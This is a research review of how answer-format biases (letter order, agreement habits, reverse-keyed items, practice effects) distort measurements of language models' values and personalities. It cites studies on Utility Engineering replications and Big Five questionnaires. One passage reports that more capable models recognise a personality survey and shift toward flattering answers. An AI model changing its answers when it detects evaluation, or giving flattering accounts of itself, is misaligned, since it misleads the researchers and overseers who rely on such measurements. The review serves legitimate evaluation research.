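A weakening letter bias, like a falling lapse rate, could raise the average confidence in *Utility Engineering* without any change in preferences. Letter bias made small models look decided in the raw census data, but it makes them look undecided after averaging. Averaging, the control that removed a false trend in entropy, could therefore create a false trend in confidence.

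The larger base models probably had no hidden opinion on the census questions. Their letter bias was weaker, so an opinion should have begun to show, but their averaged answers were still close to even. The data don't settle whether the smallest models had a hidden opinion.

A different average, the geometric mean of the odds, can do better. In the last row of the table, the odds of X are 300 to 1 in one order and 3 to 100 in the other. Their product is 9, and its square root gives the true odds, 3 to 1. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Park and Lee (2026) study a method of this kind, which multiplies each option's probabilities in an order and its reverse. With two options, the method cancels any bias that multiplies the odds by a fixed factor.

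But not every bias works like that. The small model in the first section's illustration, which lapses on 60% of questions and then picks A, gives X a probability of 0.98 when X is option A and 0.38 when it is option B. The square-root method combines these into 85%, which is closer to the true 95% than the 68% from ordinary averaging. The method also needs exact probabilities. With ten sampled answers per order, as in *Utility Engineering*, the model in the last row of the table would pick A all twenty times in 72% of cases, and no formula could recover its preference from those answers. Companies that sell access to their models rarely reveal the probabilities, which is why Didenko and colleagues call reordering the options the only workable remedy for those models.

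### Facts about nobody in particular

The census questions ask for facts about a person, not for values. When the prompt describes no person, "What is this person's sex?" has no answer, and a sensible respondent with no information should choose each option equally often. An even split is not reasonable for the question about childbirth, because anyone who knows a little about Americans would say that a random one has probably not given birth in the past year. In the models with public weights, the results also held when the researchers asked in the second person or told the model to answer as a member of a US household.

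They then repeated the analysis with about 1,500 questions from American opinion polls and 2,300 from international surveys of attitudes and values, leaving out OpenAI's models because of the cost. Again, every model's answers were closer to an even split than to any group's answers. This extends the finding to opinions. A model with firm and unusual values would also match no group, but its answers would not be close to an even split.

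### Biases unlike human ones

Survey researchers have long known that the form of a question affects people's answers, and their corrections might also work for language models. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested this idea with 2,578 pairs of questions and nine models, mostly from the Llama 2 family. In some pairs, the second version had a change known to sway people, such as reversed options or an added "Wouldn't you agree". In others, it had only typing errors or scrambled letters, which do not normally change people's answers.

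No model showed the human pattern across all five biases, and every model reacted to at least some of the misspellings. The results showed no steady trend with model size. The chat models, which developers had trained further on human ratings, reacted less than base models to the changes that sway people but more to the misspellings. Where both kinds of model reacted to a misspelling, the effect was on average 81% larger in the chat models.

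Later results are mixed. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) describes 2025 work in which models' reactions to rewording did mirror human biases. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Braun in which models tended to answer "No" in English, whereas people tend to agree. A correction designed for children who agree too readily may still work on a model, but researchers would first have to measure the direction of the model's bias.

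### Order bias in 2026

On exam questions, the order of the options now has little effect on the best models' answers. Ok and colleagues rotated the options and measured how often a model's choice changed. Across 41 open models and 12 benchmarks, more accurate models changed their choices less often (a rank correlation of −0.95). They also asked three of OpenAI's models the same questions twice, with the options in the same order, to measure how much the answers changed without reordering.

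| Model | Answers that changed after reordering | Answers that changed when asked again |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21.0% | 16.8% |

Reordering made a clear difference only for GPT-6 Luna. In the open models, answers changed mostly where the two leading options were close in probability, which fits the earlier finding that order affected Qwen3-8B's answers most when the model was uncertain.

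In the same study, combining each order of the options with its reverse raised the open models' accuracy by 2.8 percentage points on questions with at least three options, but it also raised the share of questions with a consistently wrong answer by 6.2 points. A value test has no answer key, so researchers would see only that the answers had become more consistent.

Small models' survey answers still depend heavily on the order of the response options. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the response scale shifted the average answers of models built on Phi-3-mini (under four billion parameters) by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

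Even some of the strongest models show letter bias on moral questions. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten frontier models on 20 dilemmas with various amounts of reasoning, independently swapping the letters, the order and the direction of the question. With reasoning off, Claude Opus 5 picked B about 66% of the time, regardless of what B stood for. At maximum reasoning, it picked the two letters almost equally often. GPT-5.5 had little letter bias at any setting. The models' ranking by letter bias did not follow their size or release date.

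Response biases of this kind mostly vanished on dilemmas where a model had a clear preference and grew where it had almost none, which supports reading "always pick A" as indifference, at least in frontier models. But balancing the letters and the order doesn't remove every bias. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna tended to answer "yes" both when asked whether it approved of an action and when asked whether it opposed it, whichever letter meant "yes". The tendency shrank to about a third of its size when Huang reversed the question by describing the alternative action instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose".

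Huang also removed the answer letters. The models stated a decision in their own words, and other models classified it. About 97.5% of the responses contained a clear decision, and the decisions agreed well with the models' separate ratings of each action (a median correlation of 0.87). The same procedure could show whether a small model has an opinion even when its lettered answers split evenly, if the model can write a clear decision.

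## Making the test equally easy to take for small and large models

A small model may be no better at writing out a clear decision than at picking a letter. Another way to compare models fairly is to change the test until it is about equally easy to take for models of every size. Hu and Frank did this by reading answers from a model's probabilities without asking it a question. Another group gave every model the same practice before the test. The two groups studied language, knowledge and reasoning rather than values, but researchers could adapt their methods to value questions.

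### Demands that hurt weak respondents most

Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can name anything themselves. A test that required speech would not detect the words they understand. Hu and Frank predicted that demanding tests would similarly underestimate the abilities of small language models more than those of large ones. The prediction could have been wrong, since a weak model might do equally badly on any test.

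Reducing a test's incidental demands is different from making the tested skill easier. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, while presenting the sum as a word problem adds a reading task.

The researchers tested 13 base models from five families (Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral), with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They measured each ability with two tests, one more demanding than the other.

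| Ability | More demanding | Less demanding |
|---|---|---|
| Completing patterns in grids of digits | Write the missing digits | Compare the probabilities of the possible answers |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and the tempting answer |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Ask which word comes next, then read the probability of the right word | Read the probability of that word directly after the passage |
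| Telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences | Ask which of two sentences is more grammatical, 1 or 2 | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences |

The demand gap is the difference in performance between the two tests. For word prediction, it is a difference in log probability. For the other abilities, it is a difference in the log odds of a correct answer, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the accuracy.

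The gap tended to shrink as models grew, and the trend was significant for digit patterns (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and, narrowly, grammar (p = 0.046). It was not significant for tempting answers, where the larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer and so had little ability for an easier test to reveal. The Pythia family was an exception, as its gap stayed fairly flat across sizes. On grammar, the Pythia and OLMo models of every size barely beat chance when asked.

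Hu and Frank also tested OLMo 7B at ten points during its training, which avoids comparing different models. The gap shrank over training for both digit patterns and word prediction. The directly measured probability of the right word soon levelled off at a high value, while the probability measured after a question kept rising. Someone who had only asked the question would have concluded that the model was still learning to predict words.

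The same mistake is possible with model size. Suppose a small model is 80% accurate by direct measurement but 55% accurate when asked, and a large model is 88% and 85% accurate. In log odds, the directly measured ability grows by 0.61 between the two models, and the gap between measured and asked accuracy shrinks by 0.93. A curve based only on asking the models would rise by 1.53, and about three fifths of that rise would come from the shrinking gap.

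The grammar question closely resembles the value test in *Utility Engineering*. Both show two texts, ask for a label and average over both orders. (Hu and Frank class forced choice as the less demanding method, but by "forced choice" they mean comparing the probabilities of whole answers, not naming a letter.) Unlike the value test, though, the grammar question has right answers, so when a less demanding version yields higher accuracy, we know it has revealed an ability. More coherent preferences could come from the new method itself.

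### Equal practice before the test

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) prepared the models for the test instead of changing the test. They noticed that developers had begun to include questions and instructions in the first stage of training, or to choose training text by how much it improved test scores. Newer models might therefore do better on tests without knowing more.

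The researchers compared 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and fitted this equation to their scores:

accuracy = chance level + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + error

Here C is the computation used in the first stage of training, and c is the threshold, on the same log scale, below which a model only guesses. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage newer models have at equal computation.

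They then trained every model on the same practice data and tested it again. For multiple choice, they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other tests. For the mathematics test GSM8K, they used about 600,000 problems.

| Test | Difference between newer and older models, before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, lettered options | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K, written answers | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
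| ARC (school science), lettered options | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag (common sense), lettered options | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

None of the differences after practice was significant. To check the method, the researchers gave practice to only some copies of the older models. This gave those copies an artificial advantage of 8.6 points on MMLU, which shrank to 0.6 points when all the copies practised further.

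The letters mattered a great deal. When the researchers scored ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU by the probability of each option's full text, without listing the options, newer and older models differed by about one point or less, even without practice. Newer models had mostly improved at answering multiple-choice questions. This supports the earlier worry about plotting coherence against MMLU scores.

After equal practice, accuracy on MMLU still rose with computation, and the equation fitted the scores better than before. The result is encouraging for anyone who wants to apply this control to values, because a control that erased all differences between models would be useless.

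### When an ability seems to emerge

Researchers call an ability emergent when small models perform at chance and performance rises sharply beyond some size. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the size at which this happened on MMLU, using only the older models and testing them at several points during practice.

| Practice questions | Training computation at which models begin to beat chance |
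|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² operations |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ |

The threshold fell by a factor of 23, from roughly the scale of Pythia 6.9B to that of Pythia 410M. It is more likely that the smaller models learned from the practice questions how to show some knowledge they already had than that they learned the answers. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) reports that the practice data is mostly reading comprehension, whereas MMLU tests general knowledge.

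A follow-up study, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026), extended the method to 24 tests and ranked 61 models on each. With equal practice, the average agreement between the rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76, where 1 means identical rankings. Differences in preparation had apparently distorted many of the original rankings.

If practice with the test format affected value coherence the way it affects MMLU scores, coherent preferences could seem to emerge in much smaller models with practice than without it. The apparent emergence of values with scale would then partly reflect how well models of different sizes handle the format.

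### Knowing a fact in one format but not another

Both methods assume that an answer combines something the model has with an ability to report it. This may be too simple for facts. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) used 230 facts, such as the capital of France, and asked about them in six formats, including completing a sentence, answering an open question and choosing among four options. They tested OLMo-3-7B at 105 points in its training and recorded when it could first retrieve each fact in each format.

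If the model stored each fact once, it should be able to retrieve a fact in a new format as soon as it could retrieve that fact in another format and had learned to handle the new one. It failed to do so in 47.9% of the 1,031 cases that tested this prediction. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the figure was 50.3%.

But the researchers counted a model as able to handle a format once it could retrieve just a quarter of the facts that way, so some of the failures may only mean that it was still learning the format. Their other evidence is stronger. In one experiment with OLMo-2-7B, they found small groups of the model's components that mattered for one fact in one format. Disabling such a group reduced performance on that fact by 29% to 89% in that format, but by at most 8% in other formats.

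Nobody has shown that preferences work this way. If they do, a model could pass every catch item, reveal a preference when completing sentences and still fail to express it when choosing between A and B. Catch items would then overstate its reporting competence. It would also be harder to say that the model has a single preference that some formats reveal better than others.

### Scoring the options instead of the letters

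The first control suits models like the Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters in *Geometry of Values* (2026), a study of ethical dilemmas with two options. These models chose each value close to half the time and usually picked whichever option came first, so their answers reveal almost nothing about any preferences they may have.

A researcher could instead give such a model an opening like "I would prefer it if" and measure the probability of each option as a continuation. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes the usual calculation, which adds up the log probability of each token in the option, given everything before it, and selects the option with the highest total. The model doesn't have to produce a letter or process the prompt as a request to choose.

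But every extra token lowers the total, which tends to put long options at a disadvantage. Rare words lower it too. Dividing by the number of tokens removes the direct penalty for length. Hu and Frank did this for the tempting answers but not for the digit patterns. For values, the choice of method could decide the result, as in this invented example.

| | Short option (5 tokens) | Long option (12 tokens) | Favours |
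|---|---|---|---|
| Total log probability after "I would prefer it if" | −10 | −18 | Short |
| Average per token | −2.0 | −1.5 | Long |
| Total after a neutral opening | −11 | −21 | |
| Gain over the neutral opening | +1 | +3 | Long |

The gain in the last row is the better measure. It compares each option with itself in another context, so most of the effect of its length and wording cancels out. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (2024) uses the same principle to test world knowledge, by checking whether a sentence is more probable after a context that fits it than after one that doesn't. The neutral opening still has to be chosen carefully, because "The newspaper reported that" raises the probability of options that describe disasters.

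If the researcher scores each option separately, the test can't find cycles, because every option gets one number and numbers always form a ranking. Even a model with random parameters would have no cycles, so the test would show perfect coherence at every size and the flat curve would be uninformative. None of the corrections for length solves this.

To make cycles possible again, the researcher could show both options in the prompt and then score the text of each. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) similarly distinguishes scoring answers within a multiple-choice question from scoring separate statements. When both options are shown, the model no longer needs to link an option to a letter, but it still has to understand the question, and the order of the options may still matter. Alternatively, the researcher could score the options separately under several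 openings, such as "I would prefer it if" and "I would be glad to hear that", and measure how well the rankings agree. This would be a real test of coherence because the rankings could disagree.

Even then, the scores may reflect what people write rather than what the model values. *Language Models Largely Exhibit Human-like Constituent Ordering Preferences* (2025) explains that a higher log probability means the model treats a text as more likely to occur in human language. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024) uses the same quantity to estimate how plausible a sentence is. People often write that they want an end to poverty and rarely that they want an asteroid strike. A model that had learned only this pattern would produce a sensible ranking, and a larger model would probably learn it better.

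One check is to replace "I would prefer it if" with "Most people would prefer it if" and compare the two rankings. If they are the same, the scores give no reason to attribute the preferences to the model, although it could have preferences that match the majority's. If the rankings differ in a stable way, there is more reason to think the model has preferences of its own, but it could still be imitating a particular kind of writer.

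Text probabilities can still contain information that affects later behaviour. Christian (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten reward models, which score answers so that developers can train other models. Those built on Llama favoured words about agency, while those built on Gemma favoured words about communion, or connection with others. The difference persisted when their reward-model training was identical, and it was already present in the word probabilities of the original models. This difference in probabilities therefore outlasted some further training, which is one thing we would expect of a value.

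### Practising on neutral questions

The second control would keep the A/B format but give every model the same practice on questions unrelated to values, such as which of two numbers is larger. A would be the right answer to half of the questions. The researcher would run the value test before and after the practice and compare the two curves of coherence against model size.

If small models look incoherent because they can't handle the format, practice with it should raise their coherence more than that of large models. If their preferences really are less coherent, practice should change little. A mixture of the two is more likely, and the change in the slope of coherence against model size would give a rough idea of how much the format contributes to the trend.

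Practice also makes the correction for lapses more reliable. In the first section's illustration, the small model has a lapse rate of 60%, and an error of two percentage points in the catch-item score would put the corrected probability between 0.91 and 1.00. If practice lowered the lapse rate to 10%, the same error would put it between 0.93 and 0.97.

Practice on one set of multiple-choice questions removed the differences between newer and older models on ARC and HellaSwag, which are different tests in the same format. This is encouraging, but comparing numbers differs more from comparing states of the world than the practice questions did from those tests. The results of Elhelo and colleagues also suggest caution about transfer. In their study, facts that a model could already retrieve when selecting or checking an answer often failed to appear on time when it had to produce one.

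A model could also learn the wrong rule from the practice questions. Many outcomes in *Utility Engineering* contain numbers, so a model that had learned to pick the larger number would prefer $10,000 to $1,000, but also 1,000 deaths to 10. Its answers would become more coherent because it was following a simple rule. Mixing in other questions would help, such as which number is smaller or which word comes first in the alphabet. A stricter check would be to train one copy of each model only on "larger" questions and another only on "smaller" ones. If the two copies then ranked values differently, the practice would have changed more than their skill with the format.

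Training on choices can alter preferences. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, trained an open model to have particular attitudes to risk, and its choices between investments then closely matched their targets. Practice on neutral questions has no such target, but because the answers are always certain, it could teach a model to be decisive even when two outcomes are nearly equal, which would raise its average confidence. The pairs of paraphrases suggested earlier would reveal this, because a model should still split its answers about evenly between two paraphrases after practice.

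The choice of training data also affects test scores. Wang and Heckel trained one small model on 1,000 examples from each of several datasets, and its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 percentage points depending on the dataset. Their alternative needs only one labelled example, after which the model answers the test questions repeatedly and is rewarded for agreeing with its own most common answer. This gave stable results in mathematics, but on value questions it would reward the consistency that researchers want to measure.

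Equal practice may also leave models unequally prepared. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues assume that they trained every model until further practice made little difference. For a value test, checking each model on new neutral questions and reporting its score would be safer. Buchanan and Foster offer another useful measure, the total probability a model gives to the permitted labels. If A and B together get only 30%, the model has not learned the format. A total near 100% shows that it has learned to answer with a letter, but not that it picks the right one.

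Computing time is another limit, since training the 56 models took about 10,000 hours on high-end processors. A value study of one model family would take far less time, but researchers would need access to the models' parameters, which rules out many of the most capable models.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have applied either control to a curve of value coherence against model size. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) comes close to applying the first. It compares three ways of reading a model's answers to value questions: the probability of the option's letter, the probability of the full option adjusted for length, and the text the model generates. It also points out that sampling can miss less likely options. With five samples at a temperature of 0.7, an option with a probability of 10% has an 81% chance of never appearing. Applying all three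 methods to one model family at many sizes would show whether the coherence curve depends on which one is used.

The most relevant recent replication of *Utility Engineering*, *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), used neither control. It gave 20 models pairs of tasks or questions and required them to do the task or answer the question they chose. More capable models, as measured by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a combined score from several tests), had fewer cycles and stronger preferences. The researchers randomised the order of the options and estimated each model's position bias separately. This corrects for a constant pull towards one position, but not for random lapses or misread questions.

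One of the paper's results is hard to explain by random noise alone. For professional tasks, weaker models tended to agree more with other weak models than with strong ones. If weak models had the same preferences as strong ones with independent noise added, they should agree least with one another, because noise in both models' answers would weaken the correlation. Weak models may really prefer different tasks, or they may share a bias, such as choosing whichever task has the shorter description. Practice on neutral questions with options of varied length could help distinguish these explanations, since it should weaken such a bias without bringing the weak models' real preferences closer to the strong models'.

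## Personality questionnaires given to 56 models

An answering bias can make models appear to have different personalities. If one model tends to pick high numbers on a rating scale and another low ones, they will score differently on a questionnaire whatever it asks about. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, estimated how much of the difference between models comes from such biases. They used questions worded in opposite directions as a control, as Soto and colleagues did with children.

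### Forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items

"I worry about things" is a forward-keyed item for neuroticism, because agreeing with it indicates more of the trait. "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed, because agreeing indicates less. An anxious person should agree with the first and disagree with the second.

For choices between gambles, the equivalent is to put the riskier gamble sometimes under A and sometimes under B, much as order averaging does.

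Meyer and colleagues treat each answer as a sum of trait, bias and noise. On a scale from 1 to 5, where the midpoint is 3, averaging over many items removes most of the noise and leaves

forward average = trait + bias

reverse average = (6 − trait) + bias

A respondent with a trait level of 4 and no bias averages 4 on the forward items and 2 on the reverse items. A bias of 0.5 towards high numbers raises these averages to 4.5 and 2.5. Half the difference between them, plus 3, gives the trait level of 4, and half their sum, minus 3, gives the bias of 0.5. Using only the forward items would give a trait estimate of 4.5, and using only the reverse items would give 6 − 2.5 = 3.5.

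Now take many respondents and ask whether those with high forward averages also have high reverse averages. The constant 6 doesn't affect a covariance, so we need the covariance of (trait + bias) with (−trait + bias). Multiplying out gives minus the trait variance, plus the bias variance, and two mixed terms that cancel:

covariance = bias variance − trait variance

If respondents differ mainly in the trait, the covariance is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, it is positive. When trait and bias are unrelated, both averages have a variance of trait variance + bias variance, so the correlation is the difference of the two variances divided by their sum. Rearranging gives

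share of variance due to bias = (1 + correlation) / 2

### People and models

The study covered 56 instruction-tuned models: 46 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and 10 proprietary ones, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4. The models answered a 300-item Big Five questionnaire and a set of risk measures, which included both self-reports and choices between gambles. There were 29 instruments in total, counting each scale or task as one. The human answers came from existing samples of 20,993 people for personality and 1,507 for risk. In the main condition, each model saw every item in a new chat at temperature zero, which removes sampling noise.

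The table shows the correlation between forward and reverse averages for the Big Five.

| Trait | People | All 56 models | 51 models that varied their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 | +0.63 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 | +0.57 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 | +0.74 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 | +0.55 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 | +0.59 |

For neuroticism, the bias share is (1 + 0.68) / 2 = 84% among models and (1 − 0.82) / 2 = 9% among people. Across the five traits, bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the variance among models and 9% to 16% among people.

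The last column leaves out five models, including Llama-3.2-1B, that gave the same number to all 300 items. The bias share among the rest is still about 78% to 87%. Constant answers are easy to miss in ordinary scores because a model that always answers 4 scores 4 on the forward items and, after recoding, 2 on the reverse items, for an average of 3. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that human averages are often close to the midpoint too, so such a model can seem to have a typical human personality.

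Trouble with negation doesn't explain the result, since dropping the reverse items that contain negations hardly changed the correlations. A trained habit of agreeing with users probably doesn't explain it either, because some models tended to choose high numbers and others low ones.

### Differences between models, not dispositions within them

These percentages describe how models differ from one another, so they don't prove that any particular model lacks a stable disposition. A disposition that all models share adds nothing to the variance between them. Suppose the standard deviation of bias is 0.2 among both people and models, while that of the trait is 0.5 among people and only 0.1 among models. Bias then accounts for 14% of the variance among people (0.04 / (0.04 + 0.25)) and 80% among models (0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01)). The share is higher among models because they are more alike in the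 trait, not because they are more biased. That similarity would be unsurprising if their developers all aimed for a calm and helpful assistant.

But similarity between models is probably not the whole explanation. Meyer and colleagues also estimated trait and bias separately for each model, and found that the trait estimates clustered near the midpoint. If the models shared a calm character, their neuroticism estimates should have been well below it. Many of the models therefore seem to have responded only weakly to the content of the items, although a model that actually had an average personality would produce similar estimates.

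### Does the bias shrink with size?

Among the study's 46 open-weight models, the correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count ranged from −0.14 to −0.25 across traits and was never significant. With 46 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.29 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest decline in bias as models get larger.

Proprietary models, which the researchers treat as the most capable, were less biased than open-weight ones, significantly so for agreeableness and neuroticism. Their typical bias was about the same as the median person's for agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as large for openness and extraversion. Meyer and colleagues also compare models with the average of all the people, which makes both groups of models look consistently more biased. This comparison seems to overstate the models' bias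 relative to people's, because averaging over people cancels real biases that point in opposite directions.

### Consistency that comes from bias

Psychologists often judge a questionnaire by its internal consistency, usually measured by Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of k items with an average correlation of r between them,

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

By convention, an alpha of 0.7 or more is acceptable, but bias alone can produce a high alpha. For example, a group of models with identical traits and different biases might answer ten forward-keyed items. If the biases make every pair of items correlate at 0.6, alpha is 6 / 6.4 = 0.94. If five of the items are then reversed and their answers recoded in the usual way, the 20 pairs keyed in the same direction still correlate at 0.6, but the other 25 correlate at −0.6. The average correlation falls to −0.07 and alpha to −1.67, even though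 the models haven't changed.

The real models followed this pattern closely. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between items was 0.61 and alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was near zero, and alpha fell as low as −0.52 on one choice task. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated with consistency at −0.95 among models, compared with −0.41 among people. The relationship held in all ten versions of the procedure, including those where models could see their earlier answers, and was about equally strong in models above and below 7.5 billion parameters.

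A falling bias would therefore make larger models look less coherent on a questionnaire with only forward-keyed items and more coherent on a balanced one.

Stable rankings can mislead for the same reason. Didenko and colleagues ranked 20 models by how often they chose one side of a cultural value. The ranking stayed largely the same when the role, topic, language or temperature changed, even when the scores moved by more than a fifth of the scale. But they warn that if the counted option always appears in the same position, each model's preference for that position adds a constant to its score, which would help keep the ranking stable.

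### When the items don't form the expected traits

Another check is factor analysis, which did not recover the Big Five from 10-year-olds' uncorrected answers. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave a 60-item Big Five questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The models' answers varied too little for the analysis, so the researchers had each model imitate 100 fictional people. The analysis still did not recover the five traits from any single model's answers, so the researchers could not go on to the multi-group test of measurement invariance.

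The table gives averages over the five traits, from the version in which models could see their earlier answers. A comparative fit index of 0.95 or more counts as acceptable.

| | Alpha | Fit with one factor per trait | Fit with three sub-factors per trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

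Llama 2 had the highest alpha and the worst fit in the one-factor analysis, where GPT-4's answers fitted almost as well as human ones. When each trait was given three sub-factors, such as sociability and assertiveness within extraversion, the fit became much better for human answers and worse for GPT-4's. Alpha measures reliability only if the items share the structure that the formula assumes, so the high values for Llama 2 and GPT-4 are little evidence that these models have the traits. However, the variation in answers came from characters the models were imitating, so the poor fit shows most clearly that they failed to simulate a human population. It is weaker evidence about the models' own dispositions.

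The 2026 paper by Sühr, Dorner and colleagues gives an example that doesn't involve characters. Among people, the item "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait explained 0.60² = 36% of the variance in their answers. For GPT-4, asked 100 times, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained only 6%. But repeated answers from one model differ mostly because of sampling noise, so even a model with a perfectly stable trait would show a low percentage.

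### A bias that grows with capability

Reverse-keyed items reveal a habit of agreeing, but not a habit of giving flattering answers. A respondent who wants to look good will deny worrying and claim to stay calm, as a calm person would. In Meyer and colleagues' equations, this social desirability bias counts as part of the trait.

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, detected this bias by giving models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of 1 to 20 questions, with a new session for each batch. When GPT-4 saw one question at a time, its average scores were between 2.87 and 3.64 on all five traits. With 20 at a time, neuroticism fell from 2.87 to 2.02 and the other four traits rose, for an average change of 1.20 human standard deviations. A growing tendency to agree would not easily explain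 this result, and when the researchers worded every item in reverse, a change of 0.54 standard deviations remained.

The likely cause is that the models recognise the test. Given five randomly chosen questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 45% for GPT-3.5. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking such a survey shifted its answer to a single question about as much as showing it five questions at once.

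The next table gives the average change between seeing one question and ten, in human standard deviations.

| Older or less capable model | Change | Newer or more capable model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.48 | GPT-4 | 1.06 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.29 | Claude 3 Opus | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.18 | Llama 3 70B | 0.98 |

The more capable model changed more in every pair, but the study covers only eight models, all now old. The largest contrast is between two Llama models that both have 70 billion parameters, so parameter count can't explain it. Better training, or training that rewards pleasant answers, is a more plausible cause.

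A desire to look good, or a trained habit with the same effect, pushes answers towards one end of the scale, which lapses do not do. A model that always chose the more admirable of two outcomes would have no cycles in its preferences, and it would pass any catch item whose obvious answer was also the admirable one. If more capable models do this more reliably, their coherence will rise even if their lapse rates stay the same. Salecha and colleagues measured changes in scores and did not test this directly. They report an alpha above 0.93 across all 100 items, but with that many items, an average correlation of just 0.12 between items is enough to produce it.

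The result also matters for the 56-model study, whose main condition showed each item in a new chat. Flattering answers should be rarest there, so the models' answers may have been less alike in content, and closer to the midpoint, than they would be in a longer questionnaire.

### One component across 45 questionnaires

Other work suggests that models differ in more than their tendency to pick high or low numbers. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Pinocchio Dimension*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects from anxiety and mental imagery to moral values. They reduced each questionnaire to one main score per model and looked for the combination of scores that varied most across models. This combination explained 47.1% of the variance in the scores, and the next explained 12.0%.

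The researchers interpret the component as the degree to which a model presents itself as having inner experience. Cohere's small Command R7B was at the high end and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro at the low end, but two models are too few to show a trend with size. Models with high scores tended to agree that their emotions feel overwhelming when they are upset (a correlation of 0.82 with the component) and were less likely to say that they usually remain calm (−0.65). A habit of agreeing would have raised both answers, so it can't be the main explanation for this pattern.

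Social desirability is a more plausible explanation. Three psychology students rated 300 of the items, and the component was more closely associated with how unflattering an item was (0.41) than with how much it concerned inner life (0.23). The models at the low end may therefore be denying inner experience, avoiding unflattering answers, or both.

The direction of the answer scales may also affect how the results should be read. Seven of the ten items most negatively related to the component come from one questionnaire, the BIS/BAS scales, whose standard form runs from 1 for "very true for me" to 4 for "very false for me". If the researchers did not reverse that numbering, low numbers mean agreement. That would resolve an apparent contradiction, because one of the seven items is about being hurt by criticism, and models that reported overwhelming emotions would otherwise seem to deny that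 criticism hurts. It would also remove much of the contrast that the researchers draw between inner experience and impulsive behaviour.

To test their interpretation, Plisiecki and colleagues also asked the models to answer as a typical human. The models then disagreed much less on many items about imagery, inner speech and empathy. This suggests that they can use the answer scales in similar ways but differ in what they claim about themselves. However, a question about a typical human has a more obvious answer, and models are generally less biased when they are more certain.

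This component may explain some of what Meyer and colleagues call bias. A model that denies having feelings could reject both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool", and their equations would count this as a bias towards low numbers. It can't explain all of the bias, because the bias was larger on the risk instruments than on the personality scales, and because consistency also depended on keying when models chose between gambles, which involve no feelings to deny.

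The component looks more like an answering style than a personality trait. Closely related models from the same developer sometimes had very different scores, which suggests that later stages of training are a cause. The ranking also changed when the researchers invited models to answer about whatever in them works like the human experience in question. The new ranking, on a closely related score, correlated at only 0.48 with the original. An answering style could still be a disposition if it were stable, but this one changes considerably with the instructions.

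## Value ladders: do preferences follow when an option gets better?

Researchers can check whether a model responds to what the options describe by improving one option and seeing whether the model picks it more often. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar did this in their June 2026 preprint, *Incoherent Values?*, using outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer A+ to B, where A+ has more of whatever makes A attractive. A model that ranks A+ above A and A above B, but picks B over A+, has circular preferences.

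### Building the ladders

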